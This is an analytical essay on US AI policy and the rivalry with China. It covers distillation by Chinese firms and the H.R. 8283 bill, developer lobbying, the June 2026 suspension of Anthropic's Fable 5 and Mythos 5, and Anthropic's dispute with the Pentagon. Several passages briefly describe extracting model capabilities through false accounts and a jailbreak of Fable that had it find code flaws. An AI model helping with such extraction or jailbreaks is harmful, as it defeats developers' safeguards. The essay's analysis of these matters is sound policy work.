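Officials themselves seem to have doubts about the existing law. In a Taiwanese news report on the House bill, *美國防堵AI模型竊取法案引疑慮 恐阻礙創新*, 何 (2026) writes that the White House considered both the CFAA and the Defend Trade Secrets Act inadequate against large-scale extraction. A developer can still sue for breach of contract. But Sokhansanj objects that if every breach of a website's terms were theft, the word would have no limit, and people who share a streaming password would also be thieves.

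### The case for calling it theft anyway

People use the word "theft" more broadly than intellectual property law does. Someone who uses a false name and another guest's key to stay in a hotel room has stolen something, even though the hotel still has the room. Many American states make it a crime to obtain services by deception, and some call the offense theft of services. Anthropic would not sell Claude to the Chinese firms at any price. According to Anthropic and the agencies, the firms or their suppliers lied about who they were and switched to another route when developers blocked one.

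I find no better argument for the word than this one, and it is about access.

The comparison with an unpaid hotel stay is weak because the developers were often paid. The agencies described firms buying premium subscriptions in bulk and sharing them among pools of employees. The developers lost control over who learns from their models, and that loss is harder to price than a hotel room.

The other argument is about scale and purpose. *US Agencies Warn Chinese AI Firms Are Extracting Advanced AI Models* (Paganini, 2026) quotes the agencies as writing that distillation forms "the core—not merely a supplement" of the firms' development strategy. If so, these firms are living off research that others paid for. Representative Pat Harrigan, a North Carolina Republican, told Johnson (2026), in *Bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks*, that the cost to China is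 5 to 10 percent of American spending. For that price, Harrigan said, rivals can "distill and steal" while they wait for the American market to falter.

A company that can't recover the cost of its research will do less of it, which is the usual reason for having intellectual property rights. That gives Congress a reason to create a new right, but it doesn't show that anyone has violated an existing one. The strength of the argument also depends on the finding that distillation matters so much.

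### How much distillation contributes

Toner testified that the public evidence does not establish how much distillation helps Chinese developers. The size of the campaigns suggests at least some benefit, but she thought distillation was unlikely to be the only or even the main reason that Chinese firms follow American ones so closely. Sokhansanj draws a similar conclusion from Anthropic's figures. DeepSeek had by far the fewest exchanges with Claude, yet it makes some of China's most powerful models. This evidence is only suggestive, because the figures cover only the exchanges with Claude that Anthropic detected, and the agencies say that DeepSeek also distilled models from OpenAI, Google and xAI.

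The amount of distilled text can make distillation seem more or less important than it is. The agencies cite billions of tokens, which would be a very small share of the many trillions of words that Toner estimates are used to train a frontier model. But the later stages of training use far less text, and a few hundred thousand well-chosen examples can change a model a great deal.

Experiments confirm that the result depends on what the student model copies. In 2023, researchers led by Arnav Gudibande at Berkeley trained open models on ChatGPT's answers. Human raters were impressed at first, but closer tests showed that the models had picked up ChatGPT's confident style and little of its factual accuracy. Distillation worked better in DeepSeek's own R1 paper, where researchers trained a mid-sized Alibaba model on about 800,000 examples generated with R1. That model solved 72.6 percent of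 the problems from a 2024 American mathematics competition, compared with 47 percent for the same base model after reinforcement learning without a teacher. But DeepSeek could use R1's complete reasoning, which a firm distilling Claude or GPT from outside normally can't see. Neither experiment measured how much outputs from American models added to a leading Chinese model.

DeepSeek had reported that training its V3 model cost $5.6 million, a figure that shook stock markets in January 2025. In their boldest claim about the importance of distillation, the agencies called this figure misleading because it leaves out the true cost of the data DeepSeek got through distillation. SecureWorld notes that they offered no independent accounting. DeepSeek released the original V3 in December 2024, but most of the models on the agencies' list for DeepSeek, including Claude 3.7, GPT-5 and Grok 4, came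 out in 2025. Those could have helped with later versions of V3 and R1, but not with the original V3, whose reported cost made the news. Some of the GPT-4 models on the list are old enough to have helped with it. DeepSeek had also said in its technical report that the figure excluded earlier research and experiments, so it was never the full cost of the model.

Anthropic has a direct interest in a high estimate. It supports export controls on chips, and rapid Chinese progress looks like evidence that the controls don't work. In its February post, Anthropic argued that this progress depends "in significant part" on capabilities taken from American models, and that distillation at scale itself requires advanced chips, so the case for controls is stronger than it looks. That may be right, but we would expect the same progress if Chinese engineers had found ways to manage with fewer chips, and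 Anthropic published no measurement that would distinguish the two explanations. Sokhansanj proposes that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a government body that tests AI models, study the question before Congress adopts stronger measures.

### Developers who train on other people's work

The companies that complain of distillation trained their own models on books, articles and pictures, often without asking. CyberScoop notes in its coverage of the advisory that authors, artists and publishers are suing them. The companies also distill one another's models. Sokhansanj reports that Elon Musk, in his case against OpenAI, testified that xAI had done at least some distillation of OpenAI's models and that "generally AI companies distill other AI companies". The House bill would not apply to xAI because it covers only foreign persons.

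Developers reply that training on published work is fair use, a copyright exception that depends partly on whether the use turns the original into something new. They argue that a model trained on a thousand novels does not replace any of them, whereas a model distilled from Claude competes with Claude. In June 2025, federal judge William Alsup agreed that Anthropic's training on books was fair use, but held that keeping pirated copies in a permanent library was not. Anthropic later agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle the case.

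A company that defends its own training as fair use is in an awkward position when it calls distillation theft. If a developer may learn from an author's copyrighted text over the author's objection, it is hard to see why learning from Claude's text, which mostly has no copyright, should be stealing. The developers have a stronger complaint about false accounts, although a company that downloaded pirated books has its own history of improper access. This doesn't make the accusations against the Chinese firms false, since a company can treat authors badly and still be the victim of fraud.

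### Who gains, and where the House bill stands

Developers of closed models gain most from the wider meaning, because they write the terms of service. As introduced, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026* (H.R. 8283, 2026) defines a "model extraction attack" as unauthorized extraction of a closed model's capabilities, in order to build or improve another model, by getting around access controls, using false credentials, or breaking a term that forbids training on the outputs. Breaking such a term is enough by itself, so a foreign company that used its real name and paid its bills could end up on the public list of attackers. A developer could also widen the law's reach by rewriting its terms.

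The bill is also broader than its sponsors' talk of China suggests. Its "entities of concern" include any foreign person who carries out such an attack, so a startup in Paris or Toronto that did so would qualify. Its opening findings list model weights among the things that extraction attacks acquire, although distillation cannot acquire them. The State Department could not publish a developer's confidential information without the developer's permission, so an accused firm might never see the evidence. According to 何's report, critics want the definition to require both deliberate account fraud and systematic extraction, and want the government to publish a summary of the evidence for each accusation. Those changes would bring the bill close to what Sokhansanj recommends.

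Supporters of chip controls also gain an argument. FDD Action (2026), an advocacy group linked to the think tank FDD, endorsed the bill because it would close a loophole through which China distills American models "instead of training its own". However, a distiller still has to train a model. Security agencies gain a role in protecting commercial chatbots. Some of the harm would fall on ordinary customers. The agencies advise developers to give suspected distillers worse answers without telling them, and The Next Web points out that customers suspected by mistake would have no way to know. Sokhansanj also fears that new rights over outputs would spread into private lawsuits and keep legitimate open models off the market.

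Chinese firms, by contrast, have an interest in a narrow definition. If "theft" means only copying weights, using tens of thousands of false accounts is a breach of contract, and an American company would have great difficulty enforcing a contract claim in China.

The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill on April 22, 2026, and the Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 8283, Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026* (2026) put its cost at $35 million through 2031. In October, Harrigan and George Whitesides, a California Democrat, proposed a milder measure, the AI Cyber Defense Act. Under it, the National Institute of Standards and Technology would have to define distillation attacks and then write voluntary standards against them.

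In mid-November, *The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race* (Hansen, 2026) urged the passage of H.R. 8283, which had still not become law. Hansen describes distillation as something a company does "using false accounts", so fraud has become part of the definition. If Congress does not pass the bill before its term ends in early January 2027, the sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

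## What do AI developers gain in markets and regulation, and what does it cost them?

AI developers have pointed to China when asking Washington for other things besides stronger rules against distillation. Many of these requests appear in comments they sent the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy in March 2025 for its AI Action Plan, the Trump administration's main statement of AI policy. The companies wrote to the same officials within days of each other, so their requests are easy to compare.

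### What the companies asked for

AI developers may gain most from being allowed to train on copyrighted work. In its comments, OpenAI (2025) urged the government to protect such training as fair use. It argued that Chinese developers would use the material whatever the law said, and that if American companies could not, "the race for AI is effectively over". Anthropic's $1.5 billion settlement over pirated books gives some idea of the money involved. Platformer's *America crafts an AI action plan* reports that Meta wanted President Trump to declare training on copyrighted work fair use by executive order. Its columnist, who disclosed that his boyfriend works at Anthropic, noted that OpenAI and Meta were using DeepSeek's success to justify policies they had sought before DeepSeek was widely known.

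OpenAI counted 781 AI bills in state legislatures. It proposed that companies get protection from state laws on frontier models in exchange for voluntarily working with a federal office on testing and security. The government would also give these companies classified intelligence about threats such as Chinese economic espionage. OpenAI said state laws helped China because they are easier to enforce against American companies than against Chinese ones. Axios' *How tech is weighing in on Trump 2.0's AI stance* (2025) reported that Google also wanted federal law to override state AI laws.

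Both OpenAI and Anthropic wanted help with electricity. OpenAI proposed tax credits, loans, government commitments to buy computing capacity, and a law to speed up the building of power lines. Otherwise, it warned, investors' money would go to projects backed by the Chinese Communist Party. In a second submission that October, OpenAI (2025) pointed out that China had added 429 gigawatts of generating capacity in 2024 and the United States 51. (A gigawatt is roughly the output of one large nuclear reactor.)

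In its own March comments, Anthropic (2025) asked for 50 gigawatts of new power for the AI industry by 2027, and its argument did involve theft. It said developers short of power might move their training or model weights to authoritarian countries that offered cheap energy, where someone could steal the weights. But the news articles it cited were about the Middle East, not China.

OpenAI's clearest commercial use of the theft claim concerned foreign markets. The Biden administration's AI diffusion rule had sorted countries into three tiers for access to American chips. OpenAI wanted to keep the tiers, move more countries into the top one and remove the limits on how much computing power each could buy. In return, data centers in top-tier countries might have to refuse Chinese equipment and models that created security risks "such as the risk of IP theft". Such a rule could protect American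 models from theft, but it would also keep some of OpenAI's competitors out of those data centers.

OpenAI mentioned China in its case for each of its five broad strategies, so Transformer was nearly right that the company invoked China in every policy proposal. Several of the detailed proposals don't mention China, including the power-line law and faster security approval for software that federal agencies buy. In most of the document, OpenAI describes China as a competitor that might overtake the United States, and it could have made nearly all of its requests if no Chinese firm had ever stolen anything.

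### Anthropic's case for chip controls

Anthropic has argued longest and hardest for keeping advanced chips out of China. Developers need chips to train models and serve customers, so having fewer chips makes Chinese rivals less competitive.

In its March 2025 comments, Anthropic asked the government to control exports of Nvidia's H20, a chip designed for sale to China that fell just outside the existing rules. The H20 was worse than Nvidia's best chips for initial training, but it was good at generating text, which models do in great quantity during reinforcement learning. Anthropic also wanted anti-smuggling agreements with any high-risk country that hosted more than 50,000 American chips in a data center. The diffusion rule let buyers in middle-tier countries order up to about 1,700 of Nvidia's H100 chips, worth some $40 million, without review, and Anthropic suggested lowering that number.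 Anthropic's *Securing America's compute advantage* (2025), published that April, again defended chip controls. When the Action Plan came out, Anthropic's *Thoughts on America's AI Action Plan* praised its measures on power and testing but said strict export controls were still needed.

Anthropic argued that the theft of a single frontier model could greatly damage the whole system of chip controls, because a thief who takes the weights also gets the benefit of training on chips that the controls had denied. Anthropic also acknowledged that the controls make models more attractive to steal. If this is right, the policy Anthropic favors worsens the danger it warns about, and the government has to pair chip controls with better security.

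Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has made the broader case in essays. Transformer describes the "entente strategy" in his *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), in which allied countries would develop AI quickly while limiting their rivals' access to chips. They would then offer authoritarian governments a share of AI's economic benefits in return for becoming democracies. In *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* (January 2025), Amodei argued that DeepSeek's success made export controls more important, because the next stage of AI would require millions of chips. In a footnote, he took no position on whether DeepSeek had distilled Western models and, for the sake of argument, accepted the company's account of its training.

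Thirteen months later, Anthropic used its accusations of distillation to argue for the same controls. Both arguments could be sound, and the company had learned more by 2026. But Anthropic already supported the controls, so the theft claim evidently wasn't its original reason for doing so.

The controls may also favor large American developers over small ones. Gupta and Reddie (2026), in *The LLM Mirage*, criticize judging a model's danger by the computing power used to build it. Rules based on computing power bring reporting duties and demands for secure facilities, which large companies can afford more easily than small laboratories. Gupta and Reddie also blame economic interests for weakening the controls. Amodei's side lost in 2025 when the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the diffusion rule, citing burdens on industry, and lost again when the administration let Nvidia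 sell its H200 chips to approved Chinese customers in return for a share of the revenue.

### China as an argument against regulation

*Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) gives the fullest academic account of how companies use rivalry with China to argue against domestic rules. Gilad Abiri, a law professor at Peking University, uses the term "Regulation Sacrifice" for the idea that a country must give up safety oversight to win. His examples go back to 2018, when Mark Zuckerberg's notes for a Senate appearance included the point that breaking up Facebook would strengthen Chinese companies. Abiri thinks a country gains very little from the sacrifice, because any lead from deregulating would soon disappear. He cites figures showing that the performance gap between American and Chinese models shrank from nine percent to two percent in thirteen months.

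Abiri finds a similar pattern in China, where developers also gain when their government worries about falling behind. Chinese leaders describe AI as a strategic contest, and in July 2023 the government dropped a blanket licensing requirement from its draft rules for generative AI while keeping its controls on content.

His evidence about OpenAI and Google is good, but his evidence about Anthropic is weaker. He quotes Anthropic as asking the government to eliminate "regulatory and procedural barriers to rapid AI deployment", which sounds like a demand for deregulation because the quote leaves out the next words, "at the federal agencies". The passage is about getting civil servants to use AI. Anthropic certainly hoped to sell to those agencies, but elsewhere in the same document it said the government should require developers to test their models if evidence showed critical risks to national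 security.

In *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, Rachel Leach (2026) looks for the same influence in six hearings on AI oversight that a Senate Judiciary subcommittee held in 2023 and 2024. She grouped the witnesses' and senators' statements by theme and found three assumptions that industry witnesses promoted and senators adopted: that AI will bring enormous benefits, that nobody can stop it, and that American companies building it serve American values. She calls the last "AI nationalism". Rijul Gupta, who ran the company DeepMedia, warned senators against adopting China's approach to regulation, and Senator Chris Coons of Delaware worried about AI that would reinforce the values of the Chinese Communist Party.

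The dates do not fit well with Leach's suggestion that senators took this idea from the industry. Coons spoke at the first hearing, while William Dally of Nvidia, whom Leach also quotes on the need to preserve the American lead, appeared at the third, and Gupta testified at the fifth. Senators also had plenty of other sources for their views on China. None of the passages Leach quotes under this theme mentions theft, and at the first hearing Sam Altman asked Congress for regulation, in the form of an agency to license the most powerful models.

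### Do companies with the same interests say the same thing?

If developers talk about China because it benefits them, developers with the same interests should make the same arguments, but the evidence only partly supports this prediction.

Companies with different businesses all cited competition with China, but each used it to support the policy that suited its own products. Meta, which gave its models away, told the White House that export controls on open models would let Chinese companies set the world's standards. Google, which sells cloud computing abroad, asked for "balanced" export controls. Nvidia and a trade group that includes Amazon, Meta and Microsoft opposed tighter controls.

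Anthropic and OpenAI are a harder test because both make most of their money by selling access to closed models. Both would gain from weaker Chinese competition, yet OpenAI wanted to loosen the limits on chip sales to friendly countries while Anthropic wanted to tighten them. Both also faced lawsuits over training data in March 2025, but OpenAI made copyright one of its five main requests while Anthropic left it out of its recommendations.

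AI developers also disagreed over regulation. In 2024 the California legislature considered SB 1047, which would have required safety testing of the most powerful models. Transformer reports that a website funded by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz warned that the bill would let China take the lead. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it. After the bill was amended, Anthropic said its benefits probably outweighed its costs. Elon Musk, who owns xAI, said California should probably pass it.

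Self-interest can explain these positions, but it doesn't predict much if it can explain both support for a bill and opposition to it. Anthropic benefits commercially from its reputation for safety, and xAI was behind and might have welcomed a rule that slowed the leaders. In Anthropic's case, beliefs are a simpler explanation, since its founders left OpenAI partly because they were worried about safety.

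The test works even less well for theft, because the companies that profit from stronger protection are also the ones with something to steal. OpenAI and Anthropic have accused Chinese firms of distilling their closed models, while Meta had little reason to complain about people copying models that it offered for download. The incentive critique predicts this pattern, but we would also see it if the accusations were true. xAI is an exception, since it is both a reported victim of DeepSeek and, by Musk's own account, a distiller of OpenAI's models.

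Lobbying records show how much AI companies spend to influence federal policy, but they show less about why. According to Axios' *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights* (2026), Meta spent $5.99 million on federal lobbying in the second quarter of 2026, Google $3.57 million, Microsoft $2.69 million, Anthropic nearly $2 million and OpenAI $1.2 million. Anthropic spent more than $3.5 million in the first half of 2026, compared with $3.1 million in all of 2025. Anthropic listed export controls among its subjects, OpenAI listed copyright, and Meta's lobbyists concentrated on matters such as child safety and privacy. Companies do not have to report how much they spent on each subject, so the filings cannot be used to calculate what they paid to promote fear of China.

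Election spending is larger. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, and Andreessen Horowitz launched a political group that raised more than $100 million. The group opposes policies that it says would help China gain superiority in AI. Anthropic gave $20 million to an opposing group in the debate over regulation.

### The order of June 12, 2026

The argument that China might acquire American AI has also hurt Anthropic. On June 12, 2026, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick ordered the company not to give foreign nationals access to its newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, without a license. The order applied worldwide, and Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties, according to NewsTimes' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). It covered foreigners living in the United States, including Anthropic's foreign employees. The company could not reliably check its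 users' nationality, so it shut off both models for everyone within hours.

Lutnick relied on two legal powers, which Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) sets out. One allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other lets the Commerce Department require a license when it sees an unacceptable risk that a product will reach military intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia. iTnews' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* reports that Lutnick warned of that risk in his letter, but he did not explain what led him to see it.

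In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), Anthropic said it understood the real concern to be a jailbreak of Fable that officials had described only verbally. The jailbreak consisted largely of asking the model to read a particular body of code and fix the flaws. Anthropic said that the flaws found this way were minor and already known, and that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could do the same work. Anthropic is an interested party, but if its account is right, withdrawing the two models did little to keep that ability from China.

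In a letter published by Representative Liccardo's office (2026), House members also asked what the factual basis was for the finding about military intelligence and whether the department had followed the required interagency process. Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, later told a House committee that there had been no interagency review and that the law didn't require one, S&P Global (2026) reported.

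The order lasted eighteen days. On June 26 Lutnick allowed a group of trusted partners to use Mythos 5 after a review of what he called "diversion risks", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that he lifted the controls on June 30 and that the company restored access the next day. DW reports that Anthropic agreed in return to conditions that included actively looking for security problems.

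Anthropic had some reason to expect the government to control its models. In 2025 it told the White House to treat powerful AI as a "critical national asset" and to restrict exports of certain model weights. It had also withheld an earlier Mythos model from general use because of the model's hacking abilities. Even in its protest, Anthropic said the government should be able to block unsafe deployments, though through a fair and transparent process set out in law.

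The warnings probably made the order easier to justify, but the public evidence doesn't show that they prompted it, and there are reasons to doubt that they did. Neither of Lutnick's legal grounds depends on them. Anthropic had asked for limits on exporting weights, whereas the order covered people who used the models through Anthropic's own service and never received the weights. OpenAI, which had shown much less support for controls on weights, also limited access to its new GPT-5.6 model on June 26 after talks with the administration. Some observers suspected that the order came from a grudge. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive* (2026) notes speculation that the government had singled out Anthropic, which the Department of War had labeled a supply chain risk earlier in the year.

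The order may have helped Chinese developers. In a letter published by Senator Schiff's office (2026), five Democratic senators wrote that the share price of a Chinese AI lab on the Entity List had roughly doubled after the suspension. The suspension may not have caused the increase, but the senators' broader point is reasonable, because customers who can lose access to an American model overnight have a reason to keep a Chinese one available. The senators cited competition with China to oppose a restriction that Lutnick had justified by the danger from China.

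### Lost customers and the cost of security

In September 2025, Anthropic also stopped serving companies more than half owned by firms from China and other countries where it doesn't sell Claude, wherever those companies operated. An Anthropic executive told the Financial Times that this would cost the company revenue in the low hundreds of millions of dollars. Its annual revenue rate was then about $5 billion, so the loss was noticeable but affordable. The policy had a commercial benefit too, since some of those customers could have used Claude to train competing models.

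The cost of stronger security is harder to establish because developers do not publish what they spend on it. In June, Anthropic said that keeping Fable customers' data for 30 days to investigate jailbreaks carried "real costs" with those customers. In its 2025 comments, Anthropic asked the government to share the burden by providing faster security clearances, intelligence about attackers, and federal standards for protecting the computers that hold model weights. It also wanted the government's purchasing rules to reward stronger security, which would help companies that had already invested in it.

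Anthropic warned about threats from China that it did not promise to stop. In May 2025 it introduced stricter protection for the weights of its most capable model, including limits on how fast data could leave its systems. But the standard it was applying excluded state programs that targeted the company specifically, which are the main threat in the theft claim. This gap isn't necessarily hypocritical. Security specialists generally doubt that a private company can hold off a determined major state without government help, and Anthropic said openly what its standard left out.

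### Profiting from a policy and being right about it

Developers can reply that a company may profit from a policy and still be right about it. A lock maker gains from burglary laws, but burglary is still a problem. The logic is correct, and Anthropic can add that it has given up revenue and opposed Nvidia, a supplier that agreed in late 2025 to invest up to $10 billion in it. These actions suggest that Anthropic believes its own argument, since people seldom do such things for a belief they don't hold.

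Such sacrifices are evidence of sincerity, but they do not make the policy correct. Gupta and Reddie argue against chip controls by pointing out that DeepSeek trained R1 on chips that complied with the export rules. Anthropic answers that later models will need far more computing power. Settling that disagreement requires finding out how many chips Chinese developers have and what they could do with more, and Anthropic's profits have no bearing on either question.

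OpenAI's copyright argument is weaker. OpenAI predicted that America would lose if its companies had no fair use protection while Chinese developers used everything. Even if that is true, it leaves out the possibility of paying for the data. Platformer called it absurd to suggest that America would immediately lose if OpenAI had to buy licenses, and OpenAI did not estimate what the licenses would cost or how far they would set it back.

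## Do defense and intelligence contracts reward the framing?

Defense contracts pay AI developers directly, while rules on copyright or chips help them indirectly. The Diplomat's *US Tech Companies Embrace AI ‘Arms Race’ With China* argued in early 2025 that tech executives had a clear financial interest in talking up the contest with China, citing military contracts and private investment.

Warnings about a hostile state could bring AI companies public money in several ways. Congress and the Pentagon will buy more military AI if they believe a rival army is buying it. Officials choosing a supplier may prefer a company that already treats China as an adversary, because it seems safer to trust with secrets. Engineers who dislike weapons work may accept it if they think the alternative is Chinese military dominance. But none of this depends on theft, because a Chinese army with home-grown AI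 would alarm Congress just as much. A company can therefore win a contract by warning about China even if the theft claim contributes nothing.

### Altman's pitch to intelligence officials

In the earliest known attempt, Sam Altman asked for public money to match a supposed Chinese "AGI Manhattan Project". *Mutual AI Destruction*, Futurism's summary of a New Yorker investigation, says Altman repeated the claim from 2017 on. When officials asked for his source, he replied, "I've heard things." Kanchwala (2026), in *Sam Altman Accused Of Attempting To Secure Billions From US Government*, adds that intelligence agencies found no evidence of such a project.

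This is the strongest evidence that a developer used an unsupported story about China to ask for government money. But Futurism goes too far in reporting that one official concluded Altman had made it all up. The official's remark about a "sales pitch" leaves open whether Altman believed the story.

Altman's pitch warned of a Chinese project to build AGI, not of Chinese spies copying OpenAI's work. As far as the public record shows, it also failed. OpenAI got its first billion dollars from Microsoft in 2019, and its first large Pentagon agreement came eight years after Altman began making the claim.

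### Palantir and Scale AI

Palantir sells data analysis software to armies and intelligence agencies, and Scale AI prepares the data that developers use to train models. Transformer reports that both companies pressed for a larger Pentagon AI budget to counter China. Alex Karp, Palantir's chief executive, has said that either "we own AI" or China and Russia will. Palantir's chief technology officer, Shyam Sankar, told a Senate subcommittee in April 2023 that a pause in AI development would give away an American advantage. That July, Scale's chief executive, Alexandr Wang, told a House Armed Services subcommittee that China was spending three times as much on AI as the United States.

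Wang made the same case to President Trump in January 2025 in a full-page newspaper advertisement that read "America Must Win the AI War". Transformer reports that it ran in The Washington Post, while The Diplomat reports that it ran in The Wall Street Journal. A code below the slogan linked to a letter about China's growing abilities, with a five-point plan for winning.

The Pentagon's budget request for AI rose from roughly $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024. Transformer sets these warnings beside contracts worth up to $10 billion for Palantir and a $249 million deal for Scale, but the dates don't suggest that the contracts were simply a reward for the warnings. Scale got its deal in 2022, before Wang testified and about three years before he bought the advertisement. The Palantir figure matches the ceiling of a ten-year Army agreement from August 2025, which combined 75 existing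 contracts. The CIA's venture fund was also an early investor in Palantir, long before talk of an AI race in Washington.

Scale won a military contract about six weeks after the advertisement appeared, but the Pentagon rarely chooses a supplier that quickly, so the selection had probably begun earlier. The contract was for Thunderforge, a system meant to help commanders plan operations, which has little to do with protecting models from theft. Earlier warnings may still have helped Scale win the contract, and a company that already sells to the military has good reason to want the military's budget to grow.

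### OpenAI and the staff problem

OpenAI's usage policy banned "military and warfare" uses until January 2024, when the company deleted those words. It kept a ban on developing weapons and said it was already working on cybersecurity tools with DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. In December 2024, it announced a partnership with Anduril, which makes drones and other weapons, to improve defenses against hostile drones. The announcement cited the race with China and warned that the United States could lose its technological edge.

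By then the framing may have mattered more for persuading employees than buyers. In 2018 thousands of Google employees protested Project Maven, which used Google's software to analyze drone footage for the Pentagon, and Google let the contract lapse. In February 2025 Google dropped its pledge not to build AI for weapons. Its executives explained the change partly by citing a global competition that they thought democracies should lead.

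Competition with China has not stopped staff from objecting, however. Some OpenAI employees questioned the Anduril deal on an internal forum, The Washington Post reported, and managers replied that the work was purely defensive. In March 2026, employees of OpenAI and Google filed a court brief supporting Anthropic, a competitor that had refused military terms, in its dispute with the Pentagon, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's docket for *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

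### The 2025 agreements and what they are worth

In the summer of 2025 the Pentagon signed agreements worth up to $200 million each with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI. *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (Biddle, 2026) describes more than 400 pages of contract documents that The Intercept obtained through a lawsuit. The companies agreed to build prototypes that would "improve military advantage, military utility, or enhance military decision making", for uses ranging from logistics to intelligence and combat. Many pages are heavily redacted, but the purposes Biddle quotes concern using AI in war rather than keeping it from China.

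The Pentagon gave all four companies the same contract ceiling, although they talk about China very differently. Anthropic had campaigned for tighter chip controls, while Google had asked for "balanced" ones. The ceilings are therefore not evidence that the Pentagon offered more to companies that took a harder line on China.

The Pentagon may also pay far less than a contract's ceiling. When it announced OpenAI's agreement, it committed just under $2 million at the start. Anthropic's two-year agreement could have brought in up to about $100 million a year, or 2 percent of the company's $5 billion annualized revenue that summer. OpenAI's whole ceiling is roughly 1.5 percent of its 2025 revenue of about $13 billion. Google's parent company took in $350 billion in 2024, so the money would be negligible for it.

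Defense contracts are large enough to matter to Palantir. The ceiling on its Army contract averages $1 billion a year, and its 2024 revenue was about $2.9 billion, more than half of it from governments. Scale's $249 million deal equaled more than a quarter of its reported 2024 revenue of roughly $870 million. Direct payments could therefore easily motivate a defense supplier to keep warning about China, but they don't explain well why a frontier developer does it.

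### Anthropic refuses terms

The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon tests that explanation, because Anthropic was an established supplier and had used some of the strongest language on China of any developer. Intelligence and defense agencies had used Claude since 2024, and the Pentagon had granted the company a top-secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Anthropic let the military use Claude for foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations, but prohibited its use for mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

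In the fall of 2025 the Pentagon asked for the right to use Claude for "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its remaining restrictions but kept the two on autonomous killing and surveillance. Dario Amodei argued that Claude was not reliable enough to kill autonomously, and that existing law did not account for the surveillance AI makes possible.

On February 24, 2026, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth gave Amodei until the 27th to accept. If he didn't, Hegseth said, the Pentagon would either label Anthropic a supply chain risk and cut it off from military contractors, or use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the restrictions. Amodei refused in a public statement on the 26th. He noted that Anthropic had given up several hundred million dollars in revenue to cut off firms linked to the Chinese Communist Party and had argued for chip controls.

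Despite that record, President Trump ordered every federal agency the next day to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth announced the label and barred military contractors from doing any business with Anthropic. Within hours, OpenAI announced its own deal with the Pentagon.

Croxton (2026), in *Anthropic loses legal fight to shed DOD's designation as a 'supply-chain risk'*, notes that the label more typically goes to companies suspected of ties to adversarial governments. Hegseth had applied it to Anthropic, which wanted the government to be tougher on China. The Commerce Department later also used a power meant for foreign threats in its June order against Anthropic.

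Anthropic stood to lose much more than its $200 million agreement. It told the court that a full ban would cut its revenue from defense contractors and other Pentagon-related clients by 50 to 100 percent, and its total 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars". More than a hundred business customers had contacted it with worries about the label. Anthropic was trying to prove harm in a lawsuit, so it had reason to estimate high. Still, the figures suggest that a developer gains more from the government's trust than from its payments, since companies that sell to the government need suppliers they are allowed to use.

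### Where the dispute stands

Anthropic sued in two courts because the Pentagon had relied on two laws. In California, Judge Rita Lin ruled for the company on August 27. She found that the administration had illegally punished Anthropic for its public criticism, and that the company could not alter or shut down a model once the Pentagon had deployed it. The government's own conduct also weakened its case. On March 4, a day after Hegseth formally designated the company a risk, Under Secretary Emil Michael emailed Amodei about a possible contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here." By April, according to news reports the judge cited, the National Security Agency and NASA had begun deploying Anthropic's new Mythos model.

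An appeals court in Washington ruled 2–1 for the Pentagon on September 25, under a broader 2018 law on supply chain security. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) reports that the majority accepted that Anthropic could not access a deployed model, but reasoned that the Pentagon would need new versions, which Anthropic shapes in training. The majority also held that the Pentagon had excluded the company for refusing an essential contract term, not for its views on regulating AI. Judge Karen Henderson dissented, warning that whichever company replaced Anthropic would have to accept the government's demands or risk the same label.

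*Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk* (Huamani, 2026) reports that the decision lets the Pentagon keep removing Claude and barring it from defense work. Much of this had already happened by September, when *Top Pentagon official dismisses viral AI warning from an Anthropic researcher* (Constantin, 2026) reported that 90 percent of the Pentagon's classified AI work had left Anthropic. On October 13, the company asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. The court had not decided by November 20, when *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* (Morse, 2026) predicted that it would probably agree.

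### What each side can infer

People who think Anthropic is sincere about China can point out that it refused even though Hegseth had told Amodei in person what the consequences would be. A company that warned about China mainly to win military business would presumably have signed, as its competitors were willing to do.

Critics can fairly reply that the Pentagon never asked Anthropic to change its position on China, so the company was defending other beliefs, about surveillance and autonomous weapons. Its willingness to lose money over those beliefs makes it more believable in general, but doesn't directly test why it talks about China. Refusing also had commercial benefits. Claude became the most downloaded free app in Apple's US store that weekend. Anthropic also remained interested in government business. It spent $1.6 million on federal lobbying in the first quarter of 2026, up from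 $360,000 a year earlier, and listed defense procurement and supply chain risk among its subjects, according to Axios' *AI+ Government* (2026).

The dispute weakens a broader version of the incentive critique less. One company's refusal does not change what the government pays for, and the work went to suppliers with fewer objections. Hegseth told Amodei that many other vendors had never raised Anthropic's concerns. But this gives developers an incentive to accept the military's terms, including the "any lawful use" language that Hegseth had ordered in January for every Pentagon contract for AI services. A developer could accept that language without ever having mentioned China.

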